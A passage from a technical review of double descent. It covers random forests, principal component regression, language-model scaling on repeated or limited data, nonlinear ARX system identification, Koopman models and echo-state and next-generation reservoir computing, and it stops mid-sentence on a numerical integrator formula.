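Buschjäger and Morik (2021) reject the random-forest curve outright in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*. They object to measuring a forest's complexity by the total number of nodes in its trees. Known bounds on the error of an averaged classifier depend on the average complexity of its members, so adding trees does not make a forest more complex.

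They trained forests of 256 trees on five datasets and raised the maximum number of leaves per tree from 2 to 16,384. Test error fell steadily on four datasets and showed slight overfitting on the fifth. For single trees, test error followed a U-shaped curve on four of the five. *To Bag is to Prune* (2020) similarly objects that averaging more trees is a form of regularization, so it should not count as extra capacity.

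These results are consistent with Belkin and colleagues' measurements, which Cheng and Spiegel later reproduced with a different error measure. Buschjäger and Morik held the number of trees fixed, so they could not have seen a fall in error caused by adding trees. The two sides disagree about what to call the horizontal axis. The critics have the better case, because averaging separate models is a different operation from enlarging one model.

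A better measure of complexity is harder to find. Buschjäger and Morik estimated Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. On four of the five datasets, it was higher for forests than for single trees, although forests usually predict better. They conclude that Rademacher complexity does not predict a forest's performance. Curth and colleagues' effective number of parameters does fall as trees are added, because it depends on predictions for particular new inputs.

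### Fewer components and useless predictors

If small singular values cause the peak, a method that discards them should have no peak. *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression* (Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön, 2024) proves this for data in which a few hidden variables drive both the features and the target, and the features also contain independent noise. In the limit of many observations and features, the variance of the fit includes a sum of 1/s over the eigenvalues s of the components the model keeps. Near p = n, some eigenvalues that come from noise are close to zero, so their reciprocals are very large. If the model keeps no more components than there are hidden variables, none of these eigenvalues enters the sum and the peak disappears.

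Gedon and colleagues found the same behavior when the variances along the principal directions differ between training and test data. Keeping more components adds variance. Their theory is linear and gives no guarantee for a finite sample. Huang, Hogg and Villar likewise show that reducing the dimension with principal components avoids the divergence for some data models.

*High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (Bach, 2023) cites an earlier analysis of principal component regression that found double descent. That finding seems to conflict with the title of Gedon and colleagues' paper. In the earlier analysis, the number of selected components grows past the number of observations, and the model then takes the minimum-norm solution, whereas Gedon and colleagues' model keeps few components and so normally cannot fit noisy data exactly.

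Data with a few dominant directions also make it safer to use the minimum-norm solution, which contains no information about directions outside the training inputs. Christensen suggests regressing each new input on the training inputs, a check that requires no new targets. If the residual is small, the prediction hardly depends on coefficients that the data could not determine. A large residual means that the prediction could be far off even with almost no noise in the training data.

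Useless features also help to produce the pattern. Suppose a target depends on 10 features, with squared coefficients that sum to 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, and there are 100 observations. If the features are independent and normal, the exact formulas give a risk of 0.28 for the model with just those 10. Adding 80 useless features raises the risk to 2.75. With 190 useless features, the risk is 1.00, still more than three times the original value. A series of models that stopped at the useful features would show no peak, and the second descent reverses only part of the increase in risk caused by the useless ones. Christensen makes the general point that a correct smaller model always gives better estimates than a larger one that contains it.

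Double descent can also occur without useless predictors. Bach proves it for a single prediction problem in which the model receives more and more random projections, each a random weighted sum of all the inputs, and none useless by design. He chose this set-up because some earlier theory of linear regression changed the prediction problem from one point on the curve to the next, and so did not compare models of different sizes on the same task.

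### Whether the curve matters in practice

One defense of the original plots is that practitioners choose raw size. They set the width of a network or the number of features before training, whereas the effective number for new inputs depends on the fitted model. In the example above, raising the number of features from 66 to 90 without a penalty more than triples the risk, however the axis is labeled. Raw size may be a poor measure of complexity, but plotting risk against it shows how that choice affects the risk.

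Each method that Curth and colleagues studied has two settings. Test error can be very sensitive to the first, which is the number of leaves, boosting rounds or components. Increasing the second, which is the number of averaged models or excess features, did no harm in their experiments and made test error less sensitive to the first.

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar call double descent an "edge case", a surprising effect that rarely appears in applications, and argue that a special explanation for it has little value by itself. Their evidence is that ordinary regularization removes the peak and that scaling studies of language models generally do not show one.

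Jeffares and van der Schaar do think research on double descent has been useful. It led Heckel and Yilmaz to their rules for setting different learning rates in different layers. It also led researchers to measure complexity separately on training and test inputs, and to reconsider memorization, benign overfitting and the bias-variance trade-off. Jeffares and van der Schaar would therefore continue to study double descent, but as a test for broad theories of deep learning.

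Their case is convincing for large networks with plenty of data and well-chosen regularization. It is weaker for least-squares models without a penalty, where the peak can be very large, and for networks trained repeatedly on limited data.

### Why scaling studies of language models show no peak

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Scaling studies train models with different numbers of parameters N on different numbers of tokens D, and fit a formula to the test loss. Hoffmann and co-workers' 2022 study, known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, used

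L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where all the constants are positive and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

Standard training keeps these models far from the interpolation threshold. The Chinchilla recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens, far more than it could fit exactly. Developers who want a small model that takes little compute to run may use 2,000 tokens per parameter. Most of the text also appears only once, which acts like early stopping because the model can't fit the same noise repeatedly. Weight decay, usually 0.1, adds some further regularization.

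The absence of a peak in the fitted curves is weaker evidence than it looks. The Chinchilla formula always falls as N grows, so it could not show a peak even if the data contained one. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues point out that Muennighoff and co-workers removed most of the runs that overfitted when fitting their 2023 scaling law for repeated data. Kim and colleagues also note that in a 2020 scaling study by Kaplan and co-workers, loss eventually rose with model size when the amount of data was fixed, even with a single pass.

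### Repeated text

The clearest report of double descent in language models is *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), by Hernandez, Brown and colleagues. They trained transformers of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90 percent of the tokens were unique and the other 10 percent came from repeating a small subset. They varied the size of the subset, and hence how many times it was repeated.

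Repeating a large subset of the data a few times, or a tiny subset very many times, did little harm, and the damage was greatest in between. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1 percent of the data, or 100 million tokens, was repeated about 100 times. Its test loss was then nearly as high as that of a model with 340 million parameters. Test loss was highest where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this range the model can memorize the repeated text, but only by using a large part of its capacity.

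Along the model-size axis, they reported performance as the ratio of effective to actual model size. With 1,220 repetitions, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times as large, and at 1 billion parameters the ratio recovered to 0.8. Performance therefore dips and partly recovers relative to the expected trend, but test loss does not rise, because a model of 100 million parameters that performs like one of 55 million is still much better than one of 10 million.

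Test loss fell, rose and fell again during training when 90 percent of the tokens came from the repeated subset and that subset was repeated about 100 to 10,000 times. With 50 percent repeated tokens, the loss stayed on a long plateau instead of rising. The experiment shows epoch-wise double descent in an extreme setting and a milder slowdown in more realistic ones.

Average test loss also understated some of the damage. With only 3 percent repeated tokens, the overall loss rose no more than it would if the model were 15 percent smaller, but the same models copied a paragraph from earlier in the text only as well as models a third of their size. A small increase in average one-step prediction error can thus accompany a large loss of a particular ability.

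### Pretraining with limited data

More recent studies examine training when computing power is plentiful but text is limited. Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes through the data raised the test loss of a 300-million-parameter model. Even when they chose the best learning rate and number of passes for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had a higher test loss than the 600-million-parameter one, so choosing when to stop did not keep loss from rising with size.

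Stronger weight decay was. Kim and colleagues searched for the best combination of weight decay, learning rate and number of passes at each size.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, loss fell steadily with size and closely followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters. The formula gives about 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. The best estimated loss without the stronger weight decay was 3.75. The limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model is extrapolated from four sizes with three fitted constants, although it varied by no more than 0.02 over three random seeds.

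Kim and colleagues connect the steady fall with the theory that a well-tuned penalty removes double descent in regression. The agreement is encouraging, but their unregularized curve only rises, and it ends at 1.4 billion parameters, or seven per training token. The experiment is good evidence that large language models can overfit and that weight decay can prevent it, but it does not establish that the loss would fall a second time in a larger unregularized model.

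They also compared two ways of adding parameters. Training several 300-million-parameter models and averaging their outputs gave an estimated loss limit of 3.34, below the 3.43 for enlarging a single model. Three such models, with 900 million parameters in total, had a loss below 3.43. Increasing both the size and the number of models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. As with trees, one cannot predict the loss from the total number of parameters without knowing how they were added.

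The best weight decay depends on the setting. Large ensembles worked best when their members were trained with about half the usual optimal weight decay and twice as many passes over the data, which made each member overfit more. Weight decay did not help when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla scaling formula, because earlier formulas for repeated data could represent diminishing returns but not an increase in loss. Even with just one extra constant, the new formula fit much better than the earlier ones. Measured by this penalty, a weight decay of 1.0 reduced overfitting by about 70 percent.

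*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla formula fits poorly when data are scarce but computing power is plentiful. Its experiments included diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually refining a noisy or masked version instead of adding one token at a time. The strong weight decay chosen for ordinary language models also substantially lowered the diffusion models' loss, and the two kinds of model then performed about equally well at the sizes tested.

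## Experiments in system identification

*Deep networks for system identification* (Pillonetto, Aravkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which an engineer chooses a family of models, fits the parameters to measured inputs and outputs, and tests the fitted model on other data. If the model fails, the engineer revises an earlier choice, often the family.

The traditional rule of parsimony is to choose a model family just flexible enough to capture the system's dynamics. Engineers often apply this rule with a formula that adds a penalty for each parameter to the logarithm of the training error. With 400 observations, an extra parameter improves the Akaike information criterion only if it cuts the mean squared training error by more than about 0.5 percent. The stricter Bayesian information criterion requires a cut of about 1.5 percent. Neither criterion is useful past the interpolation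 threshold, where the training error is zero at every model size and its logarithm is minus infinity.

Engineers also have a second tradition of starting with a very large family of models and penalizing implausible solutions. They routinely use models with more parameters than observations, but only with a carefully chosen penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such a model can predict a dynamical system well without a penalty.

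### A simulated system with 400 observations

Their main experiment uses a system that Chen, Billings and Grant published in 1990. With g = exp(−y(t−1)²), its output is

y(t) = v(t) + (0.8 − 0.5g) y(t−1) − (0.3 + 0.9g) y(t−2) + 0.2u(t−2) + (1 + 0.1u(t−2)) u(t−1),

where v(t) is independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The input u is random noise passed through a filter that removes its fastest variations.

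When the system's output is near zero, g is close to 1 and the coefficients on the two past outputs are 0.3 and −1.2, so oscillations grow by about 10 percent per step. When the output is large, g is close to zero and the coefficients are 0.8 and −0.3, so oscillations shrink by about 45 percent per step. A linear model has only one set of coefficients, so it cannot reproduce both behaviors. As a baseline, Ribeiro and colleagues used a linear ARX model with the same four past values.

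Their nonlinear ARX model predicts y(t) as a weighted sum of m random Fourier features of x(t), the vector of two past inputs and two past outputs. Each feature is

√(2/m) cos(w·x(t) + b),

with a random frequency vector w and a random phase b. They trained on T = 400 samples and tested on 100. They tried 100 model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 1,000 times the number of training samples, which is 40 to 400,000 features. They repeated the experiment 10 times at each size and plotted the median error and the range of the middle half. Past the threshold, they used the minimum-norm solution.

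As the number of features grew, one-step test error fell and then rose below the threshold, peaked near 400 features, and fell again. Free-run test error also fell beyond the threshold. The curves show medians, and rare, nearly singular datasets hardly affect a median, so the height of the peak is not comparable with the infinite average error in the theory for Gaussian features.

The two errors also level off at different values. No model can have an expected one-step error below 0.01, the variance of v(t). The lowest possible free-run error is higher, because past noise still affects the real output but never enters the simulation.

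On the training data, free-run error approached zero only at sizes well above 400 features, although one-step error was close to zero at 400. In exact arithmetic the two would reach zero together, because if every one-step prediction equals the measured value, feeding predictions back in is the same as feeding in measurements. But at the threshold the largest singular value of the feature matrix was more than a million times the smallest, so rounding left small errors in the fit, and these accumulated during the simulation.

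### The coefficient norm

The norm of the coefficients peaked at the threshold and then fell steadily as the number of features grew. Linear theory predicts this peak. For independent features of equal variance, Pillonetto and colleagues give the limiting squared norm below the threshold as r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ), where r² is the squared norm of the true coefficients and γ is the number of features per observation. With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the values used earlier to illustrate the fall past the threshold, the limiting squared norm rises from 1.25 at γ = 0.5 to 3.25 at γ = 0.9.

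The norm of the coefficients matters especially in free run. A cosine never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so this model's predictions cannot exceed √2 times that norm. A simulation can therefore be very inaccurate at the threshold, where the norm is large, but it cannot grow without limit. Polynomial features are unbounded, so a polynomial model's simulation can diverge after one bad prediction, and the second fall in free-run error may not carry over to such models.

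Pillonetto and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 training samples and a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.01. One-step test error again showed double descent when plotted against the number of features. When they plotted the same errors against the norm of the coefficients, the curve was U-shaped, with the lowest error at an intermediate norm. Curth and colleagues similarly found that double-descent curves became U-shaped when plotted against effective parameters. The U-shape suggests that an engineer would do better to tune the size of the coefficients, for instance with a ridge penalty, than to rely on adding features.

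### Choosing among exact fits

Ribeiro and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a solution when many fit the training data exactly, including the minimum-norm solution and ridge regression with progressively smaller penalties. As the ridge penalty shrank, the peak in test error became more pronounced and the solution approached the minimum-norm one, as the theory predicts.

The third method averages exact fits, as mentioned earlier. Each fit uses a random subset of T features and sets the other coefficients to zero. In the earlier example of one observation with features 1 and 2 and target 5, each subset contains one feature, and the solutions are (5, 0) and (0, 2.5). Their average, (2.5, 1.25), still predicts 5. Its squared coefficients sum to about 7.8, which is half the average for the two separate fits but more than the minimum of 5.

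Each of these fits is exactly at its interpolation threshold, so it would predict badly on its own. Averaging helps because the fits make different errors. When m = T, there is only one possible subset and nothing to average, but when m = 10T, two random subsets share only about a tenth of their features. Error can therefore fall as m grows even though each fit stays the same size.

They used averaging in most of their further experiments.

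| Data | Model | Solution past the threshold | Test errors shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Random Fourier features | Minimum norm | One-step, free-run |
| Simulated | Random Fourier features | Ridge with shrinking penalty | One-step |
| Simulated | Random Fourier features | Average of 1,000 fits | One-step, free-run |
| Simulated | Radial basis functions | Average of 2,000 fits | One-step |
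| Simulated | Random forest | Average of trees | One-step, free-run |
| Electric drives | Random Fourier features | Average of 2,000 fits | One-step |

A radial basis function is largest at a chosen center and decays with distance from it. Engineers often adjust the centers during training, which makes the fitting problem non-convex and harder to solve. Ribeiro and colleagues instead drew the centers at random and fitted only the weights, again with 400 training samples.

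The random-forest experiment used 3,000 training samples and from 300 to 300,000 leaves in total. Up to the threshold, the model was a single tree with a growing number of leaves. Beyond it, the model was an average of trees that each fitted the training data exactly, and test error kept falling. Each tree was trained on all the data in a different order, without the usual resampling, because a tree trained on a resampled dataset would not fit every observation.

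The electric-drive data come from a real machine in which two motors drive a pulley through a flexible belt. A spring holds the pulley, and a pulse counter measures its speed, which the model predicts from the control signal. The counter doesn't register the pulley's direction, so opposite motions can give the same reading. Ribeiro and colleagues used two 10-second recordings, with the first 60 percent of the measurements for training and the rest for testing. As the model grew, one-step test error followed a U-shaped curve, was large at the interpolation threshold, and fell beyond it.

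Only the minimum-norm and ridge experiments use the same fitting rule at every model size. In the others, averaging begins at the threshold, so averaging alone could have caused the second fall in test error. Curth and colleagues made the same objection to Belkin and colleagues' experiment on decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can also improve models below the threshold, but they did not use it there. They also define double descent, for models in general, as a fall in test error beyond the threshold, without requiring a peak first, so a forest meets their definition whenever averaging more trees lowers test error.

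The rise toward the peak in the electric-drive data is still good evidence, because averaging did not contribute to it. The fall is much weaker evidence that a single larger model would predict better. Fitting the minimum-norm solution to the same recordings would show whether it does. This should take little work, because the public code for these experiments, *narx double descent*, already lets users choose the dataset and the type of model.

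### Measurement noise and dependent observations

The simulated system has only white process noise, which is uncorrelated from one step to the next. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nonlinear ARX estimates are guaranteed to converge to the right answer only with this kind of noise. Real sensors also add measurement noise, which corrupts the past outputs that the model uses as inputs.

Suppose the true output keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, apart from process noise, and the sensor adds noise with a quarter of the output's variance. Regressing each reading on the previous one gives a coefficient close to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, however long the recording is. After a free run of ten steps, the model retains about 4 percent of its starting value and the true system about 35 percent. Adding more past readings would help, because together they give a better estimate of the true output than the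 latest reading alone. With a noisy sensor, the shape of the test-error curve could therefore depend on whether the model grows by adding nonlinear features or past readings. Ribeiro and colleagues varied only the number of features and left models that handle other kinds of noise to future work.

They also point out that theories of double descent assume independent regressors (the inputs to the regression). *Benign Overfitting in Time Series Linear Model with Over-Parameterization* (Nakakita and Imaizumi, 2022) partly addresses this by studying exact fits when the regressors and the noise can each be correlated over time. When all the regressors have the same correlation over time, the dependence leaves the bias unchanged but can raise the variance. The increase is large when the regressors' temporal covariance matrix is close to singular, as happens when the regressors change very slowly.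 Fitting rapidly changing noise exactly with slowly changing regressors then takes large coefficients.

When the correlation differs between regressors, Nakakita and Imaizumi found that the error can shrink as fast as with independent data if the correlations die out quickly. With long-lasting correlations, the error shrinks more slowly but can still approach the lowest possible level. However, they assume that the regressors are independent of the noise. In an ARX model, the noise at one time step becomes part of the regressors at the next, so their results do not cover the experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues.

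### Inputs unlike the training data

In those experiments, the test inputs resembled the training inputs, but a controller often drives a system differently from the way the engineer drove it during data collection. Pillonetto and colleagues tested how an exact fit performs in that case, using linear systems. They described each system by 1,000 coefficients, which give its response over time to a single brief pulse, and estimated them from 200 noisy measurements. Each measurement was the sum of the coefficients up to a random time, which is the system's output that long after someone switches on a constant input.

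One experiment compared a fit with a tuned penalty, which favors smooth responses that die out exponentially, to an exact fit that minimizes a norm based on the same preference. When the test inputs were new sums, the exact fit predicted almost as well as the tuned one. When the test input was white noise, the exact fit did much worse, while the tuned one still predicted well in many of the 100 simulated systems.

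Sums barely constrain some combinations of coefficients. If one coefficient is too high and the next is too low by the same amount, only one of the 1,000 possible sums changes. White noise multiplies neighboring coefficients by unrelated numbers, so the same two errors affect the output at nearly every step. The comparison did not vary the number of coefficients, so it provides no evidence about the shape of a double-descent curve. But it is good evidence that low error on familiar inputs past the threshold does not make a model safe to use in a controller.

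### Recurrent, state-space and neural ODE models

Later work on other models of dynamics has added little evidence about model-wise double descent. Pillonetto and colleagues survey many kinds of deep network for system identification, but their discussion of double descent in dynamical systems relies on Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. None of the studies of state-space, recurrent, Koopman or neural ODE models described below reports a peak and a second fall in test error as the model grows.

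Some experiments concern training time rather than model size. A neural ODE is a network that outputs the rate of change of a system's state, which a numerical solver turns into a trajectory. In *Hybridizing Physics and Neural ODEs for Predicting Plasma Inductance Dynamics*, Wang, Garnier and Rea (2023) trained two such models on 489 pulses from the Alcator C-Mod fusion reactor. One was purely a neural network, and the other kept two exact physical equations and used a network only for the third. In a run of 30,000 epochs, the pure network's validation loss rose and fell several times. The hybrid's loss was much more stable, though it stayed on a plateau for thousands of epochs before falling further.

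Wang and colleagues kept the size of both networks fixed, so any double descent in their results is epoch-wise. They also used a more aggressive learning-rate schedule for the long run than for the shorter ones, and Heckel and Yilmaz showed for image classifiers that step size alone can change the error curve. *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions* (2025) also discusses repeated descents in terms of training dynamics, in this case for LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that carry a memory from one time step to the next.

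A state-space model summarizes the past in a list of internal variables, its state. *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (2022) trained a linear model with 40 state variables to imitate one with 5. Many solutions for the larger model would fit the training sequences but fail on longer ones. Gradient descent found a solution that extrapolated well when the training sequences had more than 10 steps, twice the number of state variables in the smaller model. With shorter training sequences, the extrapolation error was high. Models with 100 and 200 state variables gave qualitatively identical results. The experiment shows that extra state variables can be harmless, but it could not have revealed a peak in test error at a smaller size, because all three sizes far exceed what the task needs.

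The number of features has a clearer effect in *On the choice of the non-trainable internal weights in random feature maps* (2024), which measured how long a free-running model tracks a chaotic system. With the amount of data fixed, more features gave longer accurate forecasts. The gain depended on how many features were "good", meaning neither nearly linear nor saturated over the range of the data. Models with the same number of good features had very similar distributions of forecast times, even when their total numbers of features differed. A plot against the total number of features can therefore show a peak, or any other effect that depends on capacity, in the wrong place.

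### Koopman models of robots

The most systematic study of size concerns Koopman models. These replace nonlinear dynamics with linear dynamics in a longer list of variables,

z(t+1) = Az(t) + Bu(t),

where z contains the physical state and additional functions of it. In a neural Koopman model, a network learns those functions. Abuduweili, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Law of Neural Koopman Operators*, varied the length of z from 2 to 17 times that of the physical state, and the amount of training data from 1,000 to 140,000 segments of 15 steps. They tested two pendulums, two robot arms, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, with five random seeds for each combination. Their error measure came from simulating 15 steps ahead, so it is a short free-run error.

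With at least 64,000 segments, larger models had lower error on every system. With 1,000 or 4,000 segments, error rose with model size for the four-legged robot and the humanoid. Abuduweili and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between data and capacity. Their theory describes only the classical U-shaped curve. For a list of n well-behaved functions and m observations, it bounds the error by the sum of a term that grows as √(n log n / m) and one that shrinks as a power of n. The bound holds only when m is larger than a multiple of n log n, which excludes models past the threshold.

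The absence of a second fall in test error is weak evidence that larger models would not show one. For the humanoid, 1,000 segments contain 795,000 target values. The largest model has about 1.2 million parameters, and the next largest about 490,000. By Belkin and colleagues' counting rule, only the largest model would be past the threshold, and that rule is a rough guide for a model with this structure. Abuduweili and colleagues also kept the version of each network with the lowest validation error during training, which tends to remove a peak.

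A simpler experiment in the same paper crosses the threshold. It used networks trained for a damped pendulum. The learned functions were frozen, and only A and B were refitted, using the minimum-norm solution and one-step transitions from separate trajectories. The models had between 5 and 67 regressors, so with 10 transitions the smallest was below the threshold and the largest was far above it. With that much data, the smallest model had the lowest one-step error for all five seeds, and the largest models had the highest. The largest model was the best for every seed only with 5,120 or more transitions. Any second fall in error at 10 transitions was too small to make a large model better than the smallest one.

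The robot experiments also show that lower prediction error does not always mean better control. Abuduweili and colleagues used their models to make the simulated four-legged robot follow recorded movements, and counted the steps before it strayed too far from them. The robot lasted 66 steps on average with neural Koopman models trained only to predict. It lasted 95 with a Koopman model that used fixed polynomial functions, although that model's prediction error was about 20 times that of the largest neural model.

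## Reservoir computing: theory and simulations that depart from the pattern

Reservoir computing trains a linear readout on fixed nonlinear functions of the past, much like the nonlinear ARX models with random features. Despite this similarity, according to a recent theoretical analysis, a simple kind of reservoir does not show double descent. In simulations of a pendulum, adding data made forecasts fail, but for a reason other than double descent.

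### Echo state networks

An echo state network feeds a signal u(t) into a network with fixed random connections. The state of the network, x(t), is a list of m numbers, one per node, and follows

x(t) = tanh(W x(t−1) + V u(t) + b),

where W contains the connections between nodes, V the input connections and b a constant for each node. The function tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1. The prediction is ŷ(t) = C x(t), and training adjusts only C, usually by ridge regression.

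The effect of each input on the state should fade with time, so designers usually scale W so that its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is at most about 1. Since W, V and b stay fixed, a reservoir of m nodes has m trained coefficients per output. By analogy with random features, one would expect test error to peak where m equals the number of training steps.

### The claim that fading memory prevents the peak

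Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *A Random Matrix Perspective of Echo State Networks*, analyzed a linear version, without tanh or b. They trained it on n separate input sequences of T steps each. The target for each sequence is a weighted sum of its T inputs plus noise, and the readout uses only the final state,

x(T) = V u(T) + WV u(T−1) + W²V u(T−2) + …

This state depends linearly on T numbers, so it can vary in at most T directions. A reservoir of 1,000 nodes that receives 50-step sequences has at most 50 useful features, so its capacity is much lower than that of a model with 1,000 independent features.

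Older inputs pass through W more often and fade. In the theory, an input that is k steps old has weight μₖ = φᵏ, where φ is at most 1. (The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would make older inputs count for more and contradict its own explanation.) If the inputs are independent with variance 1, noise of variance σ² adds

σ²α/(1 − α), with α = (1/n) Σ μₖ²/(μₖ + κ)²,

to the test error when n is large. The quantity κ is an effective penalty that solves

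κ (1 − (1/n) Σ μₖ/(μₖ + κ)) = λ.

The bias also contains the factor 1/(1 − α), so both parts of the error become very large as α approaches 1. Moakher and colleagues argue that this does not happen in an echo state network, because most of the weights are close to zero, the features are nearly low-rank, and α stays below 1. They allow an exception only when memory does not fade at all and the penalty vanishes. In their simulations, ridge regression on the raw inputs had a peak near T = n, while the network's error curve was smooth.

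The same group's longer paper, *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025), reports a similar contrast as the number of nodes grows. Test error peaked for random projections when there were about as many nodes as training sequences, but the linear echo state network showed no such peak.

### Checking the claim

Features that are nearly low-rank still have full rank. When T is no larger than n, α tends to the number of nonzero weights divided by n as the penalty goes to zero. Every power of φ is nonzero, so at T = n this limit is 1 whether or not memory fades. The longer paper derives the same limit and then argues that the weights decay to zero "in numerical computations". This can happen on a computer, since with φ = 0.5 an input 53 steps old has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the relative rounding error of standard arithmetic. But then the peak is missing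 partly because of rounding, and it would return if memory faded more slowly.

The formulas above give the size of the effect. The table shows the error added by noise, in multiples of σ², for 100 sequences of 100 steps.

| Penalty λ | No fading (φ = 1) | Fading (φ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.5 | 0.43 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 50 | 1.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 500 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5,000 | 88 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 50,000 | 860 |

With fading and a penalty of 10⁻², the added error is 0.43σ² for sequences of both 50 and 100 steps, so there is no peak. With a penalty of 10⁻⁸, it is 1.0σ² at 50 steps, 88σ² at 100 and 9.5σ² at 200, so it rises and then falls a second time. The longer paper proves its formula only for more sequences than steps, so the values at 100 and 200 steps are extrapolations. Even so, they suggest that fading memory makes the peak much smaller at a given penalty but doesn't eliminate it.

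Penalties this small occur in practice. Martinuzzi (2025), in *Minimal Deterministic Echo State Networks Outperform Random Reservoirs in Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, searched penalties down to 10⁻¹⁷ for some reservoirs, and the best value in one example was 10⁻¹². These penalties are not divided by the number of training steps, so they are even smaller on the table's scale.

The theory also describes an easier task than forecasting. Its training sequences are independent draws, while forecasting normally uses one long recording in which each reservoir state closely resembles the one before. The model predicts a single number from each sequence and never receives its own predictions as inputs. An earlier analysis by Couillet and co-workers (2016) treated a single time series but assumed a fixed input and target instead of random ones. Neither analysis establishes whether free-run error has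 a peak.

Fading memory can still help. In simulations by Moakher and colleagues, the network beat ridge regression applied to the raw inputs when there were few training sequences and the target depended mainly on recent inputs. With more data, ridge regression overtook the network, which had discarded older information that ridge regression now had enough data to use.

### An inverted formula for the best penalty

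Both papers also give a formula for the best ridge penalty when the inputs are independent with equal variance:

λ = (T/n) × ‖θ‖²/σ²,

where θ contains the true coefficients. The fraction ‖θ‖²/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio, so by this formula cleaner data need a stronger penalty. This contradicts the standard result, in which the fraction is the other way up, as it is in Nakkiran and colleagues' formula for the best penalty. Dobriban and Wager proved it in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015), and *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) and *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) restate it.

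The papers' own risk formula agrees with the standard result. Without fading, and with r² = ‖θ‖² and γ = T/n, the error above the noise level is

(κ²r² + γσ²)/((1 + κ)² − γ).

Setting its derivative to zero gives κr²(1 + κ − γ) = γσ²(1 + κ). Without fading, the equation for κ becomes λ = κ(1 + κ − γ)/(1 + κ), so the best penalty is λ = γσ²/r². The printed formula has the signal-to-noise ratio inverted.

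The mistake raises test error considerably when the data are clean. With T = n, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the printed formula gives a penalty of 4 instead of 0.25, and the error above the noise level is 2.86 instead of 1.56. Always predicting zero would give 4. Moakher and colleagues report that test error in their simulations was lowest close to the printed value. This could happen with either version of the formula if the signal-to-noise ratio was close to 1, because the two versions give the same penalty at 1.

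### Next-generation reservoir computing

Next-generation reservoir computing has no random network. It computes its features directly from the last k states of the system:

x(t+1) = x(t) + W g(x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−k+1)).

Here x is the state of the system itself, and g contains a constant, the k states and some nonlinear functions of those states. Ridge regression sets the weights W. The method closely resembles a nonlinear ARX model without an external input.

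Zhang, Roque dos Santos and Cornelius (2024), in *How more data can hurt*, applied it to a simulated magnetic pendulum. An iron bob swings above three identical magnets at the corners of a triangle until friction brings it to rest at one of them. Which magnet it stops at is very sensitive to its starting position. Each training trajectory began with the bob at rest in a different place and contained 3,000 noise-free steps, 0.01 time units apart. The model used the current and previous states (k = 2) and had 21 features, of which the nonlinear ones were the magnets' exact force terms.

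Zhang and colleagues measured two kinds of error. For the free-run error, they started the model from many positions and counted how often it predicted the wrong magnet. Random guessing would be wrong about two thirds of the time. For the error in the learned flow map, the rule that takes the true state to the state one step later, they compared the true and predicted one-step changes in velocity on a dense grid of positions.

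The fitted flow map kept improving with more training trajectories. Free-run predictions also improved at first, but with enough trajectories every forecast diverged to infinity. With a penalty of 0.01, the model predicted the wrong magnet 23 percent of the time after training on 10 trajectories, 18 percent after 100, and every time after 1,000. Stronger penalties delayed this failure to larger training sets.

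Forecasts still diverged when Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact force terms with 1,000 randomly centered radial basis functions, so the exact terms were not responsible. With 100 training trajectories, the fit to the flow map had visible errors, but only about 20 percent of the predicted magnets were wrong. With 1,000 trajectories, the fit was nearly perfect and every forecast diverged.

### Why a better one-step fit became unstable

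The features include each velocity twice, once for the current step and once for the step before. The two values are almost equal when the steps are only 0.01 time units apart, so the corresponding columns of the data matrix are nearly identical. The condition number of a matrix, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, measures this kind of redundancy. It was around 10³ for the current features alone and for the delayed features alone, but typically around 10¹⁰ for the two together. Using a hundred times as many trajectories did not remove the redundancy.

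Regression can determine the sum of two such weights accurately while leaving their difference nearly free. Zhang and colleagues compared the weights with those of a numerical integrator, a formula that advances a differential equation in small steps. The closest standard one, the two-step Adams–Bashforth method, is

x(t+1) = x(t) + Δt (1.5 f(t) − 0.5 f(t−1)),

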